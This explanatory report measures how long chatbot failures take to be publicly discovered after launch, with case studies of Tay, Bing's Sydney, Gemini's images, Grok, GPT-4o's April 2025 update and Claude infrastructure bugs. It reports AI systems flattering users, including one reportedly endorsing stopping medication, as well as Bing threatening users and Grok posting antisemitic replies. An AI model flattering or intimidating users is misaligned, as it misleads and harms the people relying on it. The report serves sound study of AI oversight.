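# How long language-model failures take to be discovered after launch

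## What launch, failure and discovery mean, and when each clock starts

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are services that companies build around these models. They sometimes fail after launch, for example by flattering users, insulting strangers, or doing their ordinary work a little worse than they did the week before. The public learns of some failures within a day and of others only after months. A failure's discovery delay is the time from the launch of the faulty version until the public learns of the failure.

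People ask about these delays partly because some argue that developers can make AI systems safe by trial and correction if users find faults soon after release. OpenAI made a modest version of this argument in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of an update that made ChatGPT fawn on its users. It wrote that, for subtle problems, "real-world use helps us spot problems". Assessing the argument requires reliable figures for the delay, but existing figures often start and stop at different events.

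### The parts of a chat service

OpenAI says it makes a model for ChatGPT by taking a base model that has already learned from a large amount of text and training it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reward signals to score answers the model writes, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model responds. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

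Before the user's first message, the service inserts a system prompt, which is instructions in ordinary language. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the company's Claude apps supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' programs send text to the model directly. The same model can therefore behave differently in the apps and through the API. Anthropic publishes a version of the prompt that some chats use when web search is off, but leaves others unpublished.

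A lot of conventional software runs around the model and its prompt. It routes each request to a machine, stores the conversation, fetches documents, filters content and sets how long the model reasons before it answers.

A fault can enter through any of these parts, and a change to the prompt or the software needs no retraining. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 about its programming assistant to three changes, all of them outside the trained model:

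- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, to spare users long waits.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from a session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every later turn, and the assistant became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, which hurt the quality of the code.

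The parts of a chatbot are not always easy to separate. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler. xAI traced the problem to a software update that had restored old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying language model.

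Outsiders see only the answers, so they can rarely tell which part has failed. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 68 publicly reported chatbot failures and attributed 76% of them to flaws in the model, 15% to deliberate abuse and 9% to technical flaws. The 9% is probably too low for failures in general, because a technical fault often looks from outside like a flaw in the model, and the collection depends on what people thought worth reporting.

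### Updates without announcements

Users of a hosted model, unlike programmers who rely on an ordinary software library, don't choose when to move to a new version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year, all under the same product name. It did not proactively announce the one that went wrong because it expected the effect to be subtle.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as any change that materially affects what users see without a matching public disclosure. They checked the public documentation of nine developers and found that eight kept release notes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. Of the seven developers that ran both a chatbot and an API, none disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was using at a given time.

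Outsiders can detect some changes to a language-model service. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach a particular model. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its most likely first words, and looked for lasting shifts. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. The providers confirmed none of the changes; two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish retraining from a change of hardware, so the total does not measure faults, but it does show how often a service may change while its name stays the same.

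Researchers can usually measure delay from the date a fault entered only if the developer later chose to publish that date. Cases with known dates therefore come disproportionately from companies that wrote post-mortems and from failures embarrassing enough to prompt them.

### Six dates

The history of a failure has up to six dates worth separating.

1. The fault enters. The faulty version launches, which means that it first reaches users outside the developer; the product itself may be years old. A limited public test counts as an earlier launch with its own date. OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small number of users before the general release, and they seemed to like it.
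2. The service produces its first bad output. This can come later than the launch, since some faults need special conditions. Anthropic's memory bug did nothing until somebody returned to a session after an hour away.
3. The first person notices. It may be a user or an employee, who may well take the output for a passing slip and tell nobody.
4. Public discovery. Someone describes the failure where outsiders can read about it, and others take it up. A first report that everyone ignores gets a separate date.
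5. The developer acknowledges the fault.
6. The developer fixes it. Repairs can come in stages: OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April 2025, and on the Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

These events do not always happen in the same order. A developer may fix a failure before describing it publicly. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of incident notices, described two bugs on 9 September 2025, after both had been fixed. One had run from 5 August to 4 September and the other from 26 August to 5 September. Sometimes the developer also finds a failure before users do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 6 June 2025 announce that the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week old because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. If no user has complained before such a notice, the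 notice is the public discovery.

The measured time to discovery can depend heavily on which dates are chosen. In a hypothetical example, a company launches a chat assistant on 12 January. On 2 March it updates the software that reads uploaded files, and the new version sometimes skips the last page of documents longer than a hundred pages.

| Date | Event | Time since the faulty version launched |
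|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 9:00 | The fault enters | 0 |
| 5 March, 14:00 | First summary with a page missing | 3 days |
| 5 March, 17:00 | A user notices the gap and assumes a slip | 3 days |
| 30 March, 10:00 | A law clerk posts a comparison of forty summaries, and others repeat the test | 28 days |
| 30 March, 16:00 | The company acknowledges the fault | 28 days |
| 8 June | The company repairs it | 98 days |

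This failure can be timed in several ways. The company responded within six hours, and one user spotted the first bad summary three hours after it appeared. The clerk's post came four weeks after the faulty update, and the repair came fourteen weeks after the update. Counting from the product's launch gives eleven weeks to discovery, but that wrongly includes seven weeks before the fault existed. If the user of 5 March had posted a complaint that nobody answered, there would be another possible date of discovery.

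Unless marked otherwise, every delay below runs from the launch of the faulty version to public discovery, which is four weeks in the invented case. Other dates are included where available. The clock starts at the launch of the faulty version to exclude time when the product worked, and because hardly anyone can date the first bad output without access to the developer's logs. It stops at public discovery because that is when outsiders can first protect themselves or press for a repair, and because private discoveries mostly leave no record. If the fault was there from the beginning, the clock starts at the product's launch. If nobody can say when the fault entered, the launch of the earliest version known to show it gives a minimum delay. Faults that nobody has found have no discovery date, so they require separate statistical methods.

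Other fields start the clock at different points, so their figures need converting before comparison. Engineers who run these services measure "time to detect" from the onset of a fault to its detection, and "time to mitigate" from onset to relief, as in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025). Detection in this sense can happen entirely in private. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of incident records, starts the clock at the first harm, such as a wrongful denial, a crash or a fabricated publication. Its coders may not use the date of the first report, or the release date unless harm is the system's only use. If a fault lay dormant for two months after launch, the delay measured this way would be two months shorter than the delay measured from launch.

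### Conspicuous, statistical and delayed failures

A failure is conspicuous when an ordinary person can recognise it from a single output, as when someone asked Grok in May 2025 to confirm a baseball player's salary and received a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI dated the prompt change responsible to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours of breaking out, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI took longer to acknowledge the problem, ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day.

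Statistical failures are visible only across many outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports, for example, that the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. One goblin in a metaphor is harmless. OpenAI found the pattern in a check that followed user complaints about an overfamiliar tone, because a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in the answers asked for the word to be included. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI explained that it had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them while training a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot.

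Small losses of quality are also hard to detect. Anthropic's April 2026 length limit passed several weeks of internal testing before release, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Users have even more trouble establishing a drop that small. Suppose a model solves 80% of some class of task and an update lowers that to 77%. A tester would need to grade about 2,900 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A single user who suspects the assistant has got worse has only a few dozen tasks to judge by. Anthropic admits that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

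In a delayed failure, the harm comes after long use. In its first statement on the sycophantic update, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI conceded that it had given too much weight to people's immediate reactions and too little to how their use of the chatbot changes over weeks and months. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one answer, so it cannot show that the same user has, some weeks later, come to rely on the chatbot in place of friends. Reading a larger sample of single answers would not reveal this either, because the evidence is in the user's life.

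One update can cause more than one kind of failure. By Sunday, three days after the rollout, OpenAI could see that the new model was misbehaving, because much of the flattery was obvious from reading its responses. Any emotional reliance the model encouraged would have taken longer to appear. Plausible falsehoods are harder to classify. An invented court citation appears in a single output, but it does not count as conspicuous because a reader has to look it up to know it is false.

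A failure that is obvious to a person may not trigger an alarm. *FailureAtlas* (2026) calls a failure "silent" only if the system passes every standard health check while giving a wrong answer. A chatbot that praises Hitler in well-formed sentences can pass those checks. Human readers often detect silent failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one automated system over time, people reading the output made about 70% of discoveries. Silent faults in that system took ten to a hundred times as long to find as to repair.

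Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that they surfaced only through an audit, a complaint or manual review, "weeks to months later". Because this definition includes slow discovery, the count cannot be used as evidence that failures without alarms take longer to find. Bajaj also uses "delayed" for faults that people discover within hours or days, whereas this report uses the word to describe the harm.

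## News reports: Tay, Bing Chat, Gemini's images and Grok

News reports are the most plentiful evidence on discovery delays. When a chatbot fails in a way readers can see, reporters record what it produced, who complained and what the company did next, often timing events to the hour. Four of the best-documented cases are Microsoft's Tay (2016) and Bing Chat (2023), Google's Gemini images (2024) and xAI's Grok (July 2025).

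Tay's and Grok's failures were discovered within hours, which fits the reputation all four systems have for failing publicly almost at once. The earliest known complaint about Gemini's images came eight days after launch, and the problem became widely known only after eighteen days. Bing Chat's failures took either five days or more than eleven weeks to be discovered, depending on whether a test in India counts.

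### Tay (2016)

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked like an American teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay predates the large language models behind later chatbots. Microsoft built it from anonymised public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians (Hernandez, 2016, *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants*). The company also meant Tay to learn from its users, and promoted it by saying that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*).

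Tay began posting racist and sexist tweets on the day it launched. Some denied the Holocaust or praised Hitler. One used a sexual insult about the game developer Zoë Quinn, who posted a screenshot and said it had taken only hours to ruin the bot. Twitter users noticed the change, and the Wall Street Journal and other outlets reported it. Just after midnight on 24 March, the account signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, puts the whole run at 16 hours.

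On Thursday 24 March, Microsoft told reporters that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and that it was making adjustments. It removed the offensive tweets, but many survived as screenshots, the news agency AFP noted in *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). Microsoft issued a full apology on Friday 25 March.

Tay was shut down 16 hours after launch. The first offensive tweet and the first complaint both came within that period, but the coverage does not give their times, so discovery took some hours, probably well under 16. Hernandez counted over 96,000 tweets on the account, about 100 a minute.

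Accounts of the cause differ. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft listed the filters, user studies and stress tests that preceded the launch, blamed a coordinated attack by some users, and admitted a "critical oversight" in not preparing for it. Ingram thought part of the trouble was that Tay repeated what users wrote, apparently with no filter for racist terms. Hernandez reported that some of the offensive tweets parroted users while others seemed to be Tay's own. If Microsoft was right about the attack, the users who exposed the fault were looking for one, and it might have taken longer to appear in ordinary conversation.

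Microsoft accidentally released Tay again on 30 March during a test. According to an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the bot tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft quickly took it offline again.

Tay's first run was too short to measure with dates recorded only to the day. The AI Incident Database's entry for it, *Incident 6*, lists the date as 23 March in one field and 24 March in another. That one-day discrepancy is longer than the whole episode, though it would hardly matter for a fault that lasted months.

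### Bing Chat (2023)

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, as a "limited preview" (Microsoft, 2023). Anyone could try sample queries, but people had to join a waiting list to use the chatbot itself, and many got in only during the following week. The first reports of hostile replies came soon after.

- 12 February: A user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and the film not yet out. When the user argued, it replied "You have not been a good user" and offered a button for admitting the mistake. The user posted the exchange on Reddit.
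- 15 February: The programmer Simon Willison gathered this and other exchanges in a blog post, *Bing* (2023). In one, a student who had extracted the chatbot's system prompt received the assurance that it would do no harm unless harmed first. The post went on to draw over a million visitors, as he reported in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023).
- The same week: The New York Times put on its front page a conversation in which the chatbot told its columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.
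- 18 and 19 February: By this weekend Microsoft had limited how much users could chat with Bing. OnMSFT (2023), a site that covers Microsoft, reported on 21 February that the company was loosening the limits again.

By this record, the behaviour was discovered five days after launch and was notorious after about eight. Microsoft at first played it down. A little over a week after launch, it published *The new Bing & Edge*, on what it had learned so far. Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023) quotes the company as saying that the chatbot could slip into an unintended style, but only after "a lot of prompting", so most users would never see it.

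Even a conspicuous failure may need corroboration before people take it seriously. Some of the first readers doubted that the conversations were real. Willison wrote that the *Avatar* exchange looked like a prank, but he accepted it because it resembled other people's examples and the Reddit user's history seemed genuine.

That may partly explain why an earlier report had gone nowhere. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before Bing Chat's launch, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), the chatbot had turned hostile after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply from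 the thread: "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, reports that a customer service representative replied by asking whether the thread concerned a Bing issue. Another complaint followed on 5 December. Marcus, who reprinted it, thought it already fully showed the style that became famous in February, including the passive-aggressive emoticons.

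The thread came to wider attention only on 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, described it on the social network Mastodon. It had then been on Microsoft's website for 89 days. Marcus at first thought it must be a hoax. The day before Schmidt's post, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, had written that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He said the markets were mostly India and Indonesia, in an exchange that a reader quotes beneath Marcus's article. He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

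Microsoft's official reply was that Sydney was an old codename for "a chat feature based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. If a different model insulted Gupta, its behaviour belongs to a different product, and the time to discovery for the new Bing should be counted from 7 February. But Microsoft did not say which model Gupta had been using or how it differed from the February one. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that Gupta's screenshots were authentic, though it noted that they closely resembled what Roose and others later saw. The resemblance suggests that the fault persisted even if the model changed.

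If the Gupta and *Avatar* exchanges showed the same failure, the delay should be counted from the launch of the Indian test. The version Gupta used was running by 23 November 2022, and the *Avatar* exchange dates from 12 February 2023, so the delay was at least 81 days. It could be much longer, because nobody outside Microsoft knows when that version went live.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but users had discovered this one in a test market before the launch and described it in public. Matsakis was inclined to forgive executives for overlooking a few forum posts, but criticized them for not expecting the problem anyway, given how often earlier chatbots had misbehaved when users provoked them.

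### Gemini's images (2024)

A year later Google's Gemini chatbot drew popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers as people of colour, and often would not draw white people at all. The image tool had been out for weeks when Google paused it, according to the headline of Morris (2024), *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The article reported that social media users began pointing out the fault on Wednesday 21 February and that Google announced the pause on the Thursday morning, so people following the news could easily have concluded that the public caught it within a day.

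Google's own posts date the launch of Gemini's image generation to 1 February 2024, when the chatbot was still called Bard. Google announced the feature in *Bard's latest updates*, and its Middle East and North Africa team published the same news on 1 February as *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). On 23 February, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that the feature had launched three weeks earlier, which agrees with that date (*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, 2024).

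The most detailed chronology of the complaints is *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture.

| Date in February 2024 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google launches image generation in Bard | 0 |
| 8 | Google renames Bard as Gemini | 7 |
| 9 | A Reddit user complains that Gemini will not draw people of the user's ethnicity | 8 |
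| Following days | Similar posts appear on two Reddit forums | 9 or more |
| 19 | Debarghya Das, a former Google engineer, posts four examples on X | 18 |
| 20 | Frank J. Fleming, an author, posts Gemini's images of a pope on X | 19 |
| 21 | Google admits that the images are "missing the mark" | 20 |
| 22 | Google pauses images of people | 21 |
| 23 | Raghavan publishes an explanation | 22 |

The Reddit user who posted on 9 February had asked Gemini for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and received a picture of a woman who appeared to be Indian. The user compared it with an image from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which had drawn what they wanted. Sportskeeda, a sports and entertainment site, found another Reddit complaint, from the week before the story broke, that Gemini had refused a request for white bikers.

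The post of 9 February probably counts as public discovery, because more users described the same fault on two forums in the following days. It collected over 660 upvotes, but over twelve days, including a period when the story was already widespread on X. The discovery delay was therefore about eight days. It may have been slightly shorter, since an encyclopedia entry can only give the earliest post its editors found. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) also reports, without a date, that users noticed problems shortly after the launch.

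The story then took another ten days to reach a mass audience. Das's post of 19 February had 4.1 million views by the time Know Your Meme captured it, and Fleming's had 18 million. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* follows the story from X to the technology newsletter Stratechery, the cover of the New York Post and a House Republican account, which used it to complain about "Joe Biden's America". The "one day" covers only the time from the height of the mockery on the Wednesday to the pause on the Thursday. Even the viral stage lasted longer, since Das posted more than two days before the pause.

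A user who saw the fault early could easily have taken it for chance, because one image of an unexpected face is weak evidence of a general pattern. Some of the people who replied to Fleming got white figures on the first attempt, and others got them by rewording the request. Most people, however, can see that a picture of a Black or female pope is wrong.

Raghavan named two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and "over time" the model had become more cautious than intended and begun refusing harmless requests. Google did not say whether the model became more cautious after the launch. If it did, the refusals started later than the historical errors and were discovered after a shorter delay. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin attributed the fault mostly to "not thorough testing", which implies that it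 could have been found before launch (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*).

### Grok (July 2025)

The delay was much shorter for Grok, but it is hard to decide which of two changes to measure it from. On Friday 4 July 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved the chatbot, which answers questions publicly on his social network, X. Over the holiday weekend, the company changed Grok's published system prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new prompt instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The version The Decoder quotes also requires such claims to be well substantiated. The Verge reported on the new wording on Monday 7 July.

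According to xAI, a separate change to the software around Grok went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time that Monday. On Tuesday 8 July, an account named Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied with an antisemitic remark about the surname. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it also called itself "MechaHitler". Members of Congress later complained in a letter to Musk that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times within an hour (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025).

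Screenshots spread on X, and Rolling Stone and the New York Times covered the posts the same day. xAI said it had noticed the responses that morning. It disabled the chatbot after the change had been live for 16 hours, so at about 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. in New York). This fits Czopek's chronology, in which the Grok account disowned the earlier posts at around six and announced an hour later that it was removing them. If xAI's "morning" was also Pacific time, the company took at least three hours to switch Grok off after noticing the problem.

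Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been too eager to please its users. Late on Friday 11 July xAI apologised and gave a fuller account, which Engadget quotes at length. Engineers had run ablations, removing parts of the restored instructions to see how the answers changed, and blamed three lines. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that together these lines made Grok echo whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

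The historian Angus Johnston objected that the record contradicts this. He said that in one of the most widely shared examples, nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted before Grok did, and several users were pushing back. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references came unprompted. This is a good objection to the idea that Grok merely copied its users, which was also the gist of Musk's remark. It is a weaker objection to xAI's full list, because the line about giving offence could have produced such replies even without bigoted posts in the thread.

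The weekend's prompt change could also have caused the failure. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can fundamentally change its answers. The discovery delay was well under 16 hours if xAI's account is right, but a few days if the weekend's instructions were to blame. In their letter, members of Congress assumed the longer delay, treating 4 July as the release date and asking whether tests before it had shown any sign of antisemitism. Outsiders cannot tell which is right, because the only evidence for the later date is xAI's own investigation.

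The broadcaster DW reported that while xAI was removing the posts, it used the Grok account to credit X's "millions of users" with helping it identify faults quickly. Users did find the fault quickly, but the posts had spread widely by the time Grok was off. Maginative (2025) reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdogan.

### Shorter cases

Enough dates are known for other episodes to estimate, at least roughly, how long discovery took. Czopek covers the three earlier Grok cases below. Willison's post of 15 February describes the errors in Bing's launch demonstration. Marcus (2023), in *The rise and fall of Microsoft’s new Bing*, gives the lifespan of Galactica, a model Meta trained on scientific papers.

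| Case | Faulty version launched | Public discovery | Developer's response | Discovery delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica writes fake science, including a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass | 2022 | Within three days | Meta withdrew it after three days | Three days at most |
| Bing's launch demonstration contains invented financial figures | 7 February 2023 | By 14 February 2023 | Not reported | Up to seven days |
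| Grok ignores sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Date not published | By 23 February 2025 | xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out | Unknown |
| Grok brings up "white genocide" in unrelated answers | 14 May 2025, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | 14 May 2025 | xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt on 15 May | Hours |
| Grok doubts the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust | 14 May 2025, if xAI is right about the cause | By 16 May 2025 | xAI blamed the same unauthorised change | About two days |

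The errors in Bing's demonstration were the hardest of these to spot. Microsoft had chosen the examples and presented them publicly, but the mistakes came out only when Dmitri Brereton, an independent critic, compared Bing's answers with the original documents. Bing's summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts, for example, contained made-up numbers. Checking was tricky for people too. Brereton also said Bing had made up a power cord for a cordless vacuum cleaner, but Willison later found that a version with a cord existed.

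In February 2025, users asked Grok to display its reasoning and found an instruction to ignore unwelcome sources. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had added it, believing it would help. He did not say when, so the delay before discovery is unknown and may have been hours or days.

### What news reports leave out

Reporters are good at establishing when a product launched and when its maker withdrew or repaired it, because companies announce both. They also preserve outputs that the company later deletes, as they did with Tay's and Grok's posts. They are less reliable about what happened in between. A reporter usually hears of a failure when it is already spreading, and may report that day as the start, as Morris did with Gemini. Reporters had to rely on xAI to learn when Grok's faults began. xAI gave times for the faults of May and July 2025, when it was under pressure to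 explain itself, but not for those of February.

The larger gap concerns failures that never became news, and the Indian forum thread suggests what these look like. At least two people had described Bing's hostility on Microsoft's own website, but no reporter noticed for almost three months. Microsoft had not initially disclosed that it was testing a chatbot in India, as Matsakis points out, so reporters had little reason to look. The thread surfaced only because a later version of the same chatbot became famous for the same behaviour. If Microsoft had quietly fixed the fault in January, or cancelled the product, Gupta's complaint and the failure it described would probably still be unknown.

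The short delays in these cases show that the public can find a conspicuous failure within hours or days of a launch, but not what share of failures it finds that fast, because news reports cover only failures that somebody has noticed and persuaded others to look at. A lack of complaints also isn't good evidence that a system is working, even for the company that runs it. Parakhin believed that Sydney had gone a year without complaints of this kind, although two were on his company's forum.

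## Developers' post-mortems: updates that made models worse

After some failures, the developer publishes a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and why. Post-mortems draw on internal records, so they can give the date a fault was introduced, its cause and the tests that missed it, details that reporters usually have to guess. But the company at fault writes them and chooses which faults to disclose. Outsiders can check little of what they contain, though in two of the four cases below, employees or users have supplied evidence that does not quite match the official account.

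The four developers' accounts appeared between eight days and more than five months after the first faulty version launched. In most cases, users noticed much sooner that something was wrong.

### GPT-4o's flattery (April 2025)

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users complained right away that it gave them unearned praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More dangerously, the chatbot reportedly endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025).

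*OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted by 26 April that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it flatters. The public therefore discovered the problem within two days. OpenAI judged the update faulty on 27 April and began the rollback on 28 April.

The update had done well in most of OpenAI's checks. The company runs new models through fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and through safety tests that at the time dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It then runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and more of them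 came back each day.

An A/B test of this kind is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because people tend to like being flattered. It was also too similar to the training, because it treated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as evidence of quality and OpenAI had just begun to train on those same clicks. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would have looked better on this test. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

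The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and launched the model. In its post-mortem, it called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how much the testers understood. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reporting for a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describe a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article implies that this happened before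 the launch, in which case OpenAI released HH after employees had already found the fault.

The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that users went back to an earlier version "with more balanced responses". That version, called GG, was from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. The two-day delay therefore applies only to the sharp increase in flattery in April. The public had been using the milder March version for about a month before Altman acknowledged its flattery, and it remained in use afterwards. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Lawsuits over long use of GPT-4o later revealed worse harms.

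On 2 May, OpenAI published its explanation that the reward signal had been weakened. Georgetown Law notes that an OpenAI model designer had also mentioned a system message with unintended effects. It adds that by July the company had not published technical details of its fixes or helped outsiders verify them.

### Claude's infrastructure bugs (August and September 2025)

In August 2025, three separate bugs got into the software that runs Claude, which Anthropic runs on three kinds of chip. This case involved no retraining. The dates below come from Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

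| Bug | Entered | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4 September, with the last of the rollout due by 18 September | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs |
| Output corruption | 25 August | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1; 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word |

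The compiler bug existed before 26 August, but a workaround had accidentally hidden it. To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software picks at random among the most likely ones. The bug sometimes made a shortcut for finding those candidates return completely wrong results. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024 for a related problem, and they removed it on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

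The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong. Few requests were misrouted for customers who reached Claude through Amazon, where the share peaked at 0.18%, or Google, where it was below 0.0004%.

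Some users reported worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of Claude's answers ordinarily disappoint people, and that half of all misrouted answers do. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall share from 5% to about 5.4%, an increase that is easy to miss among the usual complaints. Misrouting 16% would raise it to about 12%.

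Negative reports jumped on 29 August, 24 days after the routing error was introduced. That is a reasonable date for public discovery, since earlier complaints had produced no results and it is unclear whether this bug caused them. Anthropic confirmed two bugs on its incident page on 9 September, after 35 days, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. It published the full explanation, which covered three bugs, on 17 September, after 43 days.

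The corrupted characters were easier to see, and Anthropic removed them from its Opus models within about three days. This was probably the same 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1 that the company had reported earlier, according to Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the problem. Its evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and they did not run continuously on the servers that customers used. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Nobody immediately connected the jump in complaints on 29 August with the routine change made that day.

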